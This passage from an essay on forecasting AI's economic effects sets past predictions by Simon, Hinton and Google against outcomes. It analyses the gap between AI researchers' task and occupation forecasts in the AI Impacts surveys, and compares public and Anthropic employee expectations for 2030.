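Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay gave AI as Normal Technology its name, base their forecast that adaptation will take decades on what happened with electricity. A factory once ran on a single large steam engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric one and kept everything else, which gained them little. The large gains came about 40 years later, after they had rearranged factories around assembly lines and changed how they hired and trained people.

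Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that laboratory work can supply what is missing. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on their argument, contrasts AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's driverless cars, which needed many years of trials on real roads. If most work resembles driving, developers will have to put each version into use, find out what goes wrong and try again. Much of what an agent needs to know is also secret or unwritten.

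*Lab vs. Life* gives two replies that people who expect fast change might make. First, AI may be able to adapt itself to the job. Unlike a motor, which could not learn how a factory worked, an agent can read a firm's documents and operate the software its staff already use, as the agents in the RLI did. Second, slow firms may not have decades to adapt, because new companies with no old habits to change could take their customers, as Uber took customers from taxi firms.

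The first reply is strong, because firms fill vacancies all the time without reorganising. A new employee learns how an office works within months. If an agent could do the same, electricity would be a poor comparison. Narayanan argues that current systems can't, because a model's understanding of a problem doesn't improve as it works in the way a person's does after sleeping on it. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether developers will soon produce this capability. Even if they do, a firm would still need someone to answer for an agent's mistakes and would face laws written for human workers.

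If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, over the next few years agents will do more and more of the work under human direction, while people spend more time specifying what they want and checking the results. Agents that help people should succeed more widely than agents that replace them, and no single model release should be followed by sudden mass unemployment. If the opposing view is right, firms will stop hiring for a role soon after agents can do it reliably, even if the firms change nothing else, and new companies with very few employees will take business from older ones.

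The difference should appear early in freelance projects like those in the RLI, because the client buys a finished file and doesn't have to reorganise anything to get it from a machine. If agents succeed at nearly all of these projects and clients still pay people to do them, something other than capability or office routine is holding automation back. If freelancers lose this work while employees doing similar work keep their jobs, organisations are probably the obstacle, as Narayanan and Kapoor think. If both groups lose it within two or three years, their estimate of decades was far too long.

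## Past forecasts that followed a demonstration

Three of the most quoted older forecasts that followed an impressive demonstration are Herbert Simon's about machines in general, Geoffrey Hinton's about radiologists and Google's about driverless cars. All three were too optimistic about timing. But the original wording is often more careful than the versions people repeat, and only Hinton's forecast clearly came from overlooking what a job involves.

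### Machines that can do any work

By 1956 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had a program, the Logic Theorist, that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, an attempt to derive mathematics from logic. In a talk the next year, they declared that the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". They expected much to change in about ten years, as Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) notes, and thought a computer would be world chess champion by 1967. That took until 1997, four times as long as they had allowed.

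Simon's best-known forecast is that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date it to 1965, when it appeared in one of his books, but he first published it in 1960. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, quotes the lines around it. Simon was describing what would be technically possible. In the next sentence he turned to economics and wrote that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in some manual work, in operating machines such as earth-movers, in some problem-solving and in face-to-face services. (Comparative advantage means being relatively better at one thing than at others, so people can have it even if machines do everything better.)

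Simon's forecast of what machines would be able to do was badly wrong, but he did not make the automation forecast that people now attribute to him. His list of work that would stay with people has held up well.

Other people at the time saw what the early programs lacked. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that computers found pattern recognition, judgement and insight unusually difficult. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, Burck (1964) wrote of the "colossal job that remains to be done". Simon probably knew of these gaps too and expected researchers to close them quickly.

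The forecasts failed partly because the early methods worked only on small problems. A program that considers ten options at each step has 1,000 sequences to search in a three-step problem and 10 billion in a ten-step one. Danny Hillis arrived at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1974, when its AI laboratory was growing explosively. He recalled the disappointment that followed a few years later: "The simple demonstrations turned out to be just that."

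### Radiologists

Hinton had done as much as anyone to develop deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples and produced the leap in computer vision around 2012. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. He added, "It might be ten years", according to the transcript in MRI Questions' *Is the Singularity Near?* He gave both figures again to Mukherjee (2017), in *AI versus MD*. People who repeat the forecast often leave out the ten-year figure, which put the deadline in 2026.

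The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, found Hinton's argument compelling and doesn't remember the other AI researchers on stage objecting. He now distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over reading scans from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton had the expertise to make the prediction, but the advice also depended on what else radiologists do.

In 2017, a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Mousa explains in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* why this result changed so little. Most radiology models look for one condition in one kind of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to get through a day. A model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital that did not supply its training data. One radiologist told her about a model that mistakes surgical staples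 for bleeding.

Reading images is also only part of the job. A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals found that it took 36% of their time. They spent more of it supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and deciding which scans to do. If AI took over all the reading and nothing else changed, the same radiologists could handle 1/0.64, or about 1.56, times as many cases. Hospitals would need fewer of them only if demand grew by less than 56%. The number of scans per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, as digital systems made imaging faster. The 36% may be too low today because, as a reader of Mousa's article pointed out, many radiologists now read scans remotely and rarely meet patients.

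The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). An ageing population and wider health insurance account for some of the demand. If hospitals had taken Hinton's advice, today's shortage would be much worse.

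AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that Hinton has since said he spoke too broadly in 2016, meant only image analysis, and was wrong about timing but not direction. This fairly defends his prediction, but not his advice. According to MRI Questions, he learned about radiologists' other duties in the months after the talk and substantially changed his view. His is therefore the clearest of the three cases in which a forecast was wrong because the forecaster overlooked some of the job's tasks.

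Gans compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine. Their work looked unusually easy to automate, so he takes their survival as encouraging evidence about other jobs. But radiologists have protection that most workers lack. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a doctor does the final reading, and some malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks AI could already replace a great many radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* disputes this. If Katz is right, radiologists' survival is much less reassuring for people in unlicensed occupations.

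### Driverless cars

In September 2012 California's governor, Jerry Brown, rode to a signing ceremony in a Prius that steered itself. Claims Journal (2012) reported that the Google engineer Chris Urmson sat in the driver's seat. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told the audience that they could "count on one hand the number of years" before people could experience this, according to Mountain View Voice's *Governor visits Google, signs bill to OK driverless cars* (2012). In 2015 Urmson, by then director of the project, said in a talk that his eldest son was 11 and due to take a driving test in four and a half years. He said his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen", as quoted in MyJoyOnline's *Google wants self-drive cars by 2020*.

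Brin's forecast is hard to judge. In 2017 Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, began driving selected families around Phoenix with an employee at the wheel. If that service counts, Brin was on time. Waymo opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the general public there in 2020, three years after his deadline. Urmson had stated a goal rather than a probability, and his team missed it almost everywhere.

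Urmson's team knew that self-driving cars would face rare, difficult situations but underestimated how long it would take to deal with them. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, June 2015* (2015) directed readers to the same talk for examples of people running red lights and "close encounters of the bird kind". Outsiders knew less about these difficulties, and in STVP's *Self Driving Cars for Everyone* (2024), a speaker complains that an early self-driving programme made the problem look easier than it was.

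Driverless taxis have since spread quickly. The journalist Joshua Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week across six US metropolitan areas in February 2026 and operated in 15 US cities by the end of October. Fleet estimates from Bloomberg, cited by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, add up to at least 3,600 cars. That is a tiny share of the more than 250 million vehicles in the US, but people who dismissed the technology when Urmson's deadline passed were also wrong.

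Waymo's cars still depend on people. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) analysed the state regulator's data for July to September. Staff helped a car remotely about four times per 100 rides, and 47.9% of the miles had no passenger aboard. Earlier in the year, Waymo had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months. Even so, Californians took 50% more rides in September than a year earlier.

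### Two feats that led to much more

In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. People had first translated the problems into formal language, and some solutions took days, while contestants have nine hours. Only 28 months later, Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude, although there had been good reasons to think that the Olympiad result revealed little about research. Someone has already solved every contest problem, and a talented teenager can do it in an afternoon, whereas a research problem may take decades and nobody knows in advance whether the available methods will be enough.

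Programming changed in a similar way. In 2021 GitHub Copilot began suggesting the next few lines as a programmer typed. Codex, the OpenAI model it was based on, solved about 29% of 164 short function-writing problems on its first attempt. Completing a function leaves out most of what software engineers do, such as finding their way around a large program, deciding what to change and working out why a test has failed. Within five years agents were doing all of this and writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

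In both cases, a list of the tasks AI could not yet do would have been accurate, but anyone who expected AI to remain unable to do them for decades would have been badly wrong. The two cases support part of premise 3, because success at a narrow task led to success at much broader work. However, the broader work was still mathematics and programming, and neither case shows that a mathematical feat leads to success in an unrelated job. The cases do not support premise 4, because software releases have risen far less than coding activity.

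### What the fast cases have in common

The obvious candidate explanations are checkable answers, physical work, liability and long lists of rare situations. Two more cases, chess and content moderation (deciding which posts break a platform's rules), make these explanations easier to tell apart.

| Work | Can a computer check the result? | Usual harm from one mistake | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
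| Mathematics | Yes, if the proof is in a formal language | Wasted computing time | Contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis in 28 months |
| Programming | Partly, by running tests | Small, if tests catch it before release | Short functions to most of the leading labs' code within five years |
| Content moderation | Rarely | Small | Machines make over 90% of decisions at Facebook and Instagram |
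| Chess | Yes | A lost game | 40 years from the forecast to a computer beating the champion |
| Reading scans | Seldom at the time | A missed cancer | Doctors still sign the reports |
| Driving | Only partly, in simulation | A death | 15 US cities, 14 years after Brin's forecast |

Physical work cannot be the main explanation, because radiologists work with digital images and still have their jobs. Checkable answers make work easier to automate because they provide the quick feedback that Narayanan considers important. But content moderation shows that machines can take over work without checkable answers when a single mistake does little harm and no law requires a person to decide. Liability explains more about who does the work than about what AI can do. It can't explain why a model confuses staples with bleeding, though it may be why doctors still sign reports.

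Rare situations matter most when a system can't avoid them. An AI system can fail at nearly every unusual problem in mathematics and still become famous for the one it solves, but a taxi that meets a closed street with a passenger aboard has to respond. Developers have made progress in medicine and driving partly by letting systems decline difficult cases. IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease and is one of the few medical systems that US regulators allow to work without a doctor, must reject blurry photographs and refer the patient to a specialist. Waymo's cars can request help. A useful question about any demonstration is therefore how often the system will meet cases it can't handle in ordinary use, and what will happen when it does.

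None of these features explains why chess took 40 years. Computers could check the Logic Theorist's proofs in 1956 as well as they can check Claude's now, nobody was liable for mistakes, and the work was not physical. Yet decades of slow progress followed the Logic Theorist, while a rush of results followed the recent system. The difference must lie mostly in methods and computing power. Recent systems improve when developers give them more computing power and practice, whereas the early programs stalled because the number of possible sequences grew too quickly to search. Forecasters in 1957 and 2024 could therefore have seen similar feats but needed to predict slow progress in the first case and rapid progress in the second.

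Six cases are too few to settle this, especially since several of the features occur together.

### Whether AI has a history of over-promising

Muehlhauser wanted to know whether people should discount forecasts of AI because earlier ones had promised too much. He read or skimmed several histories of the field and tracked down many of the original forecasts. He found one clear period of over-promising about human-level AI, from 1956 to about 1973. Simon over-promised in that period, and so did the mathematician I. J. Good, who guessed in 1962 that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978.

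After that, most researchers became cautious. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems. Some paid off, including one that configured computer orders and was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. In a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI, only three dated from between 1971 and 1992, and all three were based on trends in computing power, not on expert systems.

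This weakens the argument that AI researchers have raised false alarms every decade. Hanson's one-in-five estimate relies on several false alarms. If researchers expected human-level AI too soon only once, their record provides little basis for an estimate. But Hanson also counted public alarm about jobs, which Muehlhauser did not study, so both can be right.

Muehlhauser also asked whether he would have believed the optimists in the 1960s. He thinks he might have if he had read for fewer than 15 hours, mostly around people like Simon. After more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon. He partly admits that this is easy to believe in hindsight, but the critics' arguments were already available. He found the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 attack on the field largely correct about the methods of the time.

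### Why lists of failed forecasts mislead

People probably remember bold forecasts that fail more readily than those that come true, because a failure makes a good story and a correct forecast soon seems obvious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 bold forecasts fail, and that people remember half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes. They will remember 30 failures and four successes, and conclude that about 88% of bold forecasts fail. A list of forecasts compiled to show that memorable AI feats misled people may have the same bias, because its author may have picked the forecasts that were easiest to remember.

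Retelling makes the failed forecasts look worse. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* quotes Simon's sentence about machines doing any work and gives it a 1985 deadline. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, contrasts Hinton's advice with a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. But technologists operate the scanners, and Hinton was talking about the doctors who read the images.

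In one case, both the demonstration and the forecast may be fictional. In 1970 *Life* magazine described a robot called Shakey and quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said the laboratory was changing computers during the reporter's visit and never demonstrated anything. But Minsky had written in 1967 that machines would take over nearly every part of human intellect within a generation.

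People also remember sceptics for claims that later seemed wrong. RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) cites Dreyfus's 1965 remark that no chess program could play even amateur chess. He was describing the programs of the day, but people remember the remark because a program beat him two years later.

Selection affects which forecasts get written as well as which ones people remember. Most early papers on AI gave no forecast, and Muehlhauser suspects that doubters had less reason to write one. If so, the surviving forecasts make the field look more optimistic than it was. The 65 published forecasts have a similar problem, since about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists, and people one writer had interviewed.

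A survey avoids some of the problems with published forecasts because it includes people who would never have published one. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said it would take longer. No computer had reached that level by 2022, so nearly three in five respondents were too optimistic. The largest group was right but is rarely quoted.

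## What AI researchers forecast when the question is asked in two ways

Michie asked his computer scientists a single question, so nobody knows whether different wording would have produced different dates. The research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 and can check this, because it asks some of them when machines will be able to do every task and others when machines will be able to do every occupation. The second group gives dates several decades later, even though the two milestones sound nearly the same.

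### The two questions

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third round of the survey, held in autumn 2023. It covered 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. Each researcher received a random selection of the questions, to keep the survey short.

One group of 1,714 people answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 people answered a question about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions included instructions to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption". The FAOL answers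 are therefore forecasts of capability, despite the question's name.

Half of the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied a year for each. The others received three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied a probability for each. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

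| Round | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Respondents in the 2016 round forecast that full automation of labor (FAOL) was 122 years away. A fourth round followed in 2024, which AI Impacts reported in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

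### One eventful year

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate 2019 survey that also gave a date of 2060. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and within a year the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 48 years earlier.

Expectations about particular tasks changed much less. Both rounds asked about the same 32 tasks, and the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, with 11 of them moving later. Salience bias would produce roughly this pattern, because a remarkable year would change people's overall impression of AI more than their view of what it can do task by task.

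The contrast is smaller than it looks, because distant dates have further to move. The wait for HLMI fell by a little over a third, from 38 years to 24. If the wait for a task eight years away had shrunk in the same proportion, its date would have moved by about two years. The tasks' dates moved by about half that much, which is weak evidence of salience bias. It also doesn't show which change was mistaken, since researchers may have been right to bring HLMI forward and too slow to revise their dates for the tasks.

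### Why the dates conflict

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI), they can do every task in every job (FAOL). FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, and it might arrive earlier, since "every task" could include things that nobody does for a living.

Each respondent answered only one of the questions, so the gap could arise without anyone contradicting themselves. But the researchers assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views about AI.

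On simple curves that reproduce the published 2023 dates, researchers give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 but FAOL only about 16%. In these curves, the chance that the milestone has not yet been reached halves every 24 years for HLMI and every 93 years for FAOL. The HLMI curve reaches a 10% chance of arrival in 2027 and the FAOL curve in 2037, as the survey's averages do.

Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know what causes it. They point out that the relationship between tasks and occupations is open to debate. A head teacher sets the timetable, manages the budget and talks to parents, but also has to notice when a decision about one will cause trouble in another. Someone who counts this as part of the occupation, but not as a task, can consistently expect full automation of labor (FAOL) to come later than machines that can do every task better than people.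 But if a machine cannot run a school, it is hard to claim that it can do every task better than people.

Other differences in wording also change the answers. People asked for the probability of HLMI by fixed years gave it an even chance within 34 years, compared with 17 years for people asked when it would reach fixed probabilities. Researchers with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else, a smaller difference. The effect of wording can't explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because the analysis gave both versions equal weight, but it shows that people aren't firmly committed to these dates.

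The date of 2116 is especially uncertain because respondents who were given fixed years usually gave no estimate for any date more than 50 years ahead. If someone gives FAOL a 20% chance within 50 years, the year in which that chance reaches 50% depends on the curve the researchers fit to the answers. If the chance that FAOL has not yet happened falls by the same proportion each year, that point is 155 years away. The 10% date of 2037 is within the range people were asked about, so it is a better basis for testing explanations.

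### How many people would have had to misunderstand

Grace and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have read "automatable" as "automated". The question's wording makes this mistake easy, because it defines when an occupation is "fully automatable" but names the final milestone "full automation of labor" (FAOL), which sounds like a description of the economy. Even specialists have read it this way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) states that the FAOL estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", which contradicts the question's definition.

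Based on the published dates, misreading can explain the whole gap only if roughly 70% or more of the FAOL group misread the question. By 2037 the HLMI curve has reached about 33%, while the FAOL average is only 10%. Suppose that the FAOL respondents who understood the question answered as the HLMI group did, and that the others gave FAOL no chance by 2037. For the average to be as low as 10%, those who understood could make up no more than about 30% of the group. If the others gave it any chance, that share would be even smaller.

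That number of researchers could have done so. If they did, they gave an automation forecast without meaning to, and they expect machines that can do all work to take roughly 70 years to actually do it. They would then reject premise 4, the claim that little stands between capability and use, even more firmly than Narayanan does.

Careless answers are a less likely cause of the gap, because about 70% of the group would have had to err carelessly, all towards later dates. Carelessness should also have affected the HLMI question. People may have been tired by the FAOL question, which came at the end of a series about particular jobs, but tiredness would have to be extraordinarily common to produce a gap this large. Since all occupations include surgeons, AI Impacts could check for carelessness by removing anyone who gave an earlier date for automating all occupations than for automating surgeons,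 and seeing whether the gap remains.

Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so some of the FAOL group may have allowed for war or another catastrophe. But to bring 33% down to 10%, they would have needed to expect about a 70% chance that a disruption would stop progress by 2037, which very few AI researchers can have believed.

Grace and colleagues also wonder whether people think of occupations, but not tasks, as involving physical work. But researchers expected AI to be able to fold laundry within ten years and install the wiring in a new house within 17, so they did not consider the automation of physical work especially distant. Unless AI takes far longer to master the last few physical skills than to master house wiring, physical work accounts for only a small part of the 69-year gap.

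### Thinking about particular jobs first

Before answering the FAOL question, everyone in that group estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The HLMI group did neither. Grace and colleagues suggest that thinking through these examples may have changed people's expectations.

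Support theory predicts a change in this direction. The vague possibility that some job will still need people should seem more likely once someone has named the job. The theory would also explain why most of the group showed the effect, since all of them answered the same questions.

The effect of naming the jobs would have to be strong. It would have to raise the odds against automation by 2037 about 4.5 times, from two to one (an estimate of 33%) to nine to one (an estimate of 10%). Naming the missing causes had a slightly larger effect in the experiment about cars that won't start, but a similar step hardly affected Hill's search planners. An effect as large as the one in the car experiment is possible here, although later studies suggest that it would be unusual.

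The answers about individual tasks give some independent support to the idea that people asked about "every task" think of too few tasks. A different selection of respondents expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematics problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Mathematicians occasionally solve such problems, so machines that were better than people at every task by 2047 should be able to solve them by then too. The three-year difference could easily be due to chance. Even so, one would expect the date for every task to be well after the date for one of the hardest, unless a single advance makes all of them possible at once.

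### Later dates are not always better dates

If naming jobs reminded researchers of work they had forgotten, 2116 is the more considered forecast and 2047 is too early. This would fit the claim that unseen tasks get too little weight. But the jobs that came to mind may have misled them. When they named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable, the most common category was computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56).

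Three years later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts it among dozens of open problems that AI, or people relying heavily on it, solved within a few months. Electricians still have their jobs, although researchers had expected AI to wire a house ten years before it solved a problem of this kind.

AI researchers seem to have relied on human projection here, like the participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments. Mathematics is very hard for people, and djbinder recalls that a few years ago leading models could not even multiply reliably. Another explanation for the list of last jobs is that AI researchers know work like their own best and may hope to keep it.

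The survey therefore gives only limited support for having people list jobs before they forecast. The list may be why respondents' forecasts were more cautious, but it can't have shown them which jobs would be hard for AI.

### An experiment that would settle it

The 2023 survey changed two things at once. The FAOL group received a different definition *and* thought about particular jobs first.

| | No jobs first | Particular jobs first |
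|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 2047 | Not asked |
| Every occupation (FAOL) | Not asked | 2116 |

AI Impacts could fill in the two missing combinations by randomly assigning researchers to answer either the HLMI or the FAOL question, with or without considering particular jobs first. It would tell everyone to assume that science continues undisturbed. With as many respondents as in 2023, each of the four groups could have about 600 people. If thinking about jobs causes the gap between the forecasts, people who consider jobs before the HLMI question should give dates well after 2047, and people who answer the FAOL question without considering jobs should give dates well before 2116. If the definition causes the gap, the FAOL dates will stay late whether or not people think about jobs first.

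A late FAOL date in both cases would not show how people had interpreted the definition. To find out, the survey could give half of the FAOL respondents two questions, first when machines *could* do every occupation and then when they *will*. People who had been confusing the two should notice the difference and give a date decades earlier for the first. Similarly, reminding half of the HLMI group that "every task" includes physical work would test whether they had been leaving it out.

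Until someone runs such an experiment, one option is to combine the two sets of answers into one forecast, as *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) proposes. Giving the two simple curves equal weight would put the 50% date at about 2067. This is reasonable if both questions measure the same belief and the wording leads some people to give dates that are too early and others dates that are too late. If most of the FAOL group were forecasting adoption, 2067 would average a capability forecast and an automation forecast, and would not be a good estimate of either.

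### What the 23% meant

A dispute about another survey was over how the published results described the answers, not the answers themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). One question was which of several scenarios the state of AI would most closely resemble in 2030. The institute first reported that experts gave a "rapid" scenario a 23% chance.

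The survey actually asked the experts to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario was the closest match. The institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, after criticism in which the pseudonymous writer titotal seems to have played an important part. According to the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

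The two statements can mean different things. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that the whole panel chooses "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody will. Another is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Both would answer 23%, but the second sees no chance of rapid progress. The original wording can also make a forecast look more cautious than it is. If an expert is certain that 60% of the panel will choose "rapid", they are certain it will be the majority view, but the report would have given the chance as 60%.

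No measurement will show which scenario the world most closely resembles in 2030, so asking about the panel's vote gives the forecasters something definite to predict. But the panel votes for the closest match, so "rapid" could win even if much of that scenario has not happened, provided the others fit worse. The corrected wording makes this clearer by referring to a scenario that matches "some of these claims".

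## What the public and AI company staff expect

In August 2026, Anthropic asked the American public and its own employees mostly the same questions about the future of AI. Both groups expected rapid progress, but the employees expected much more of it (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, *The AI expectations gap*, 2026).

Morning Consult, a polling company, surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted their answers to match the US population. Anthropic surveyed 1,334 employees from all its departments. According to a Korean summary of the study, 박정환's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), respondents judged AI's future ability to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled expert, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. They were to consider only what would be technically possible, so their answers are forecasts of capability. Half of the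 adults answered for 2027 and half for 2030, while all the employees answered for 2030.

| Expectation for 2030, unless stated | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% | 91% |
| Share of their own working time that AI could cover, on average | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work | 5% | Over half |
| Today, a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
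| Economic growth that the median person's answers imply | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The researchers calculated the growth figures by putting each person's survey answers into Anthropic's model of the economy. Nobody forecast growth directly, and another model might have given different figures. But the US economy grew by only 2.2% in 2025, so the median American's answers also imply a large effect from AI.

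Depending on the question, 12–21% of the public answered "don't know", and the researchers left them out of the percentages. Counting them would have lowered the share who expect a Nobel-level discovery from 39% to between 31% and 34%. Employees could skip a question but had no "don't know" option, so the true difference between the groups may be slightly larger than the table suggests.

The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about how fast it would improve and how much time it would save.

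### A Nobel-level discovery, but not my job

A Nobel-level discovery is among the hardest things people do. Someone who accepts premise 3 should therefore expect an AI system that can make one to be able to do most other work too, or to learn it soon. Few Americans seem to apply this to themselves. Even if everyone in the 5% also expects the discovery, about seven in eight of the people who expect it do not think AI will be able to do 80% of their own job by the same date. (This is approximate, because the 39% covers all adults and the 5% only those who work.)

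One possible reason for the public's low average estimate is that people know the unseen tasks in their own work. Physical jobs have a simpler explanation, since a system for making scientific discoveries plainly can't carry tiles up a ladder. IT之家's *Anthropic内部调查：大多数员工相信到2030年AI能完成至少八成工作* (2026) reports that workers in skilled trades, production and transport expected AI to be able to take over the smallest share of their jobs, while people in technology, business and finance expected more. Much of the public's low average may reflect how many Americans do physical work.

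Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in late September, during the run of AI results in mathematics that djbinder counted. The share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%, the largest change in any answer. The growth rate implied by the median person's answers rose only from 5.4% to 5.6%. If the mathematics results caused the rise, people took them as a sign of more scientific feats but hardly of a transformed economy. However, the survey had no comparison group that had missed the news, and the largest of many changes tends to look meaningful even when it is partly due to chance.

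### One's own job and everyone else's

People have long expected machines to affect other people's work more than their own. In a 2015 Pew Research Center survey, about 65% of Americans thought that within 50 years, robots and computers would definitely or probably do much of the work people did in 2015. Yet 80% of workers thought their own job or profession would definitely or probably still exist in its current form by then.

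If a survey asks a representative sample of workers what share of their own job AI will take over, and what share of the average job, the two average answers should match, because the average job is the average of all the workers' own jobs. Pew's questions were too different to compare this exactly. Both majorities could be right if "much of the work" means the work of the fifth of people whose jobs disappear or change.

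Recent surveys show a similar contrast, also with questions that don't quite match. In October 2026 the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026) reported that 83% of US adults expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. Half of workers were very or extremely confident that they could adapt their skills to changes in their current job. A worker can consistently believe both, since expecting to adapt to a changing job doesn't require believing that AI will leave that job unchanged. The answers about control come closer to a contradiction, since 40% of workers were highly confident that they would control their own career path, while 52% of all adults thought AI would leave most workers with little control over their futures.

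Employees also seem more hopeful about their own employer than Americans are about the country. In *Firm Data on AI*, employees expected AI to raise employment at their firm by 0.5% over three years, while executives expected it to cut employment by 0.7%. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a poll of more than 7,300 adults about AI's effects on the whole country. Subtracting negative answers from positive ones gave a score of +10 for the statement that AI will speed up economic growth and −30.4 for the statement that it will create more jobs. If employees are right about their own firms, a national loss of jobs would have to come from firms closing or from employers the survey missed.

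Young adults have also become more pessimistic about jobs in general. In a June 2026 Pew survey, 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next two decades, up from 61% in 2024 (Cross, *Young Adults' AI Job Anxiety Peaks, June 2026 Pew Survey*, 2026).

### Which estimate is wrong

When people expect less automation of their own jobs than of other people's, at least one of the estimates is wrong, but the gap alone can't show which. People may expect too much automation of other jobs because they overlook tasks they don't see, which would make their estimates for their own jobs the better guide. They may instead be too optimistic about themselves, in which case their estimates for other people's jobs would be more reliable.

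Some evidence suggests that workers have a fair idea of which jobs are more exposed to automation than others. Anthropic compared how threatened its users felt with how much of their occupation's work people already do with Claude. Elementary school teachers worried less about being displaced than software engineers did, and people use Claude for less of teachers' work. Workers could still misjudge how large the risk is, because the pattern would be the same if everyone underestimated their own risk by the same amount.

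People's expectations also seem to depend on their experience in a job. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) covers about 9,700 regular Claude users. Many of them, especially the more experienced, named judgement and management as things AI lacks. Early-career workers gave the highest estimates of how much of their work AI could do, as The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* also notes. New employees may not yet have noticed the parts of the job that rarely come up. But employers also give them simpler and better-defined tasks, which are easier for AI, so their higher estimates may be correct.

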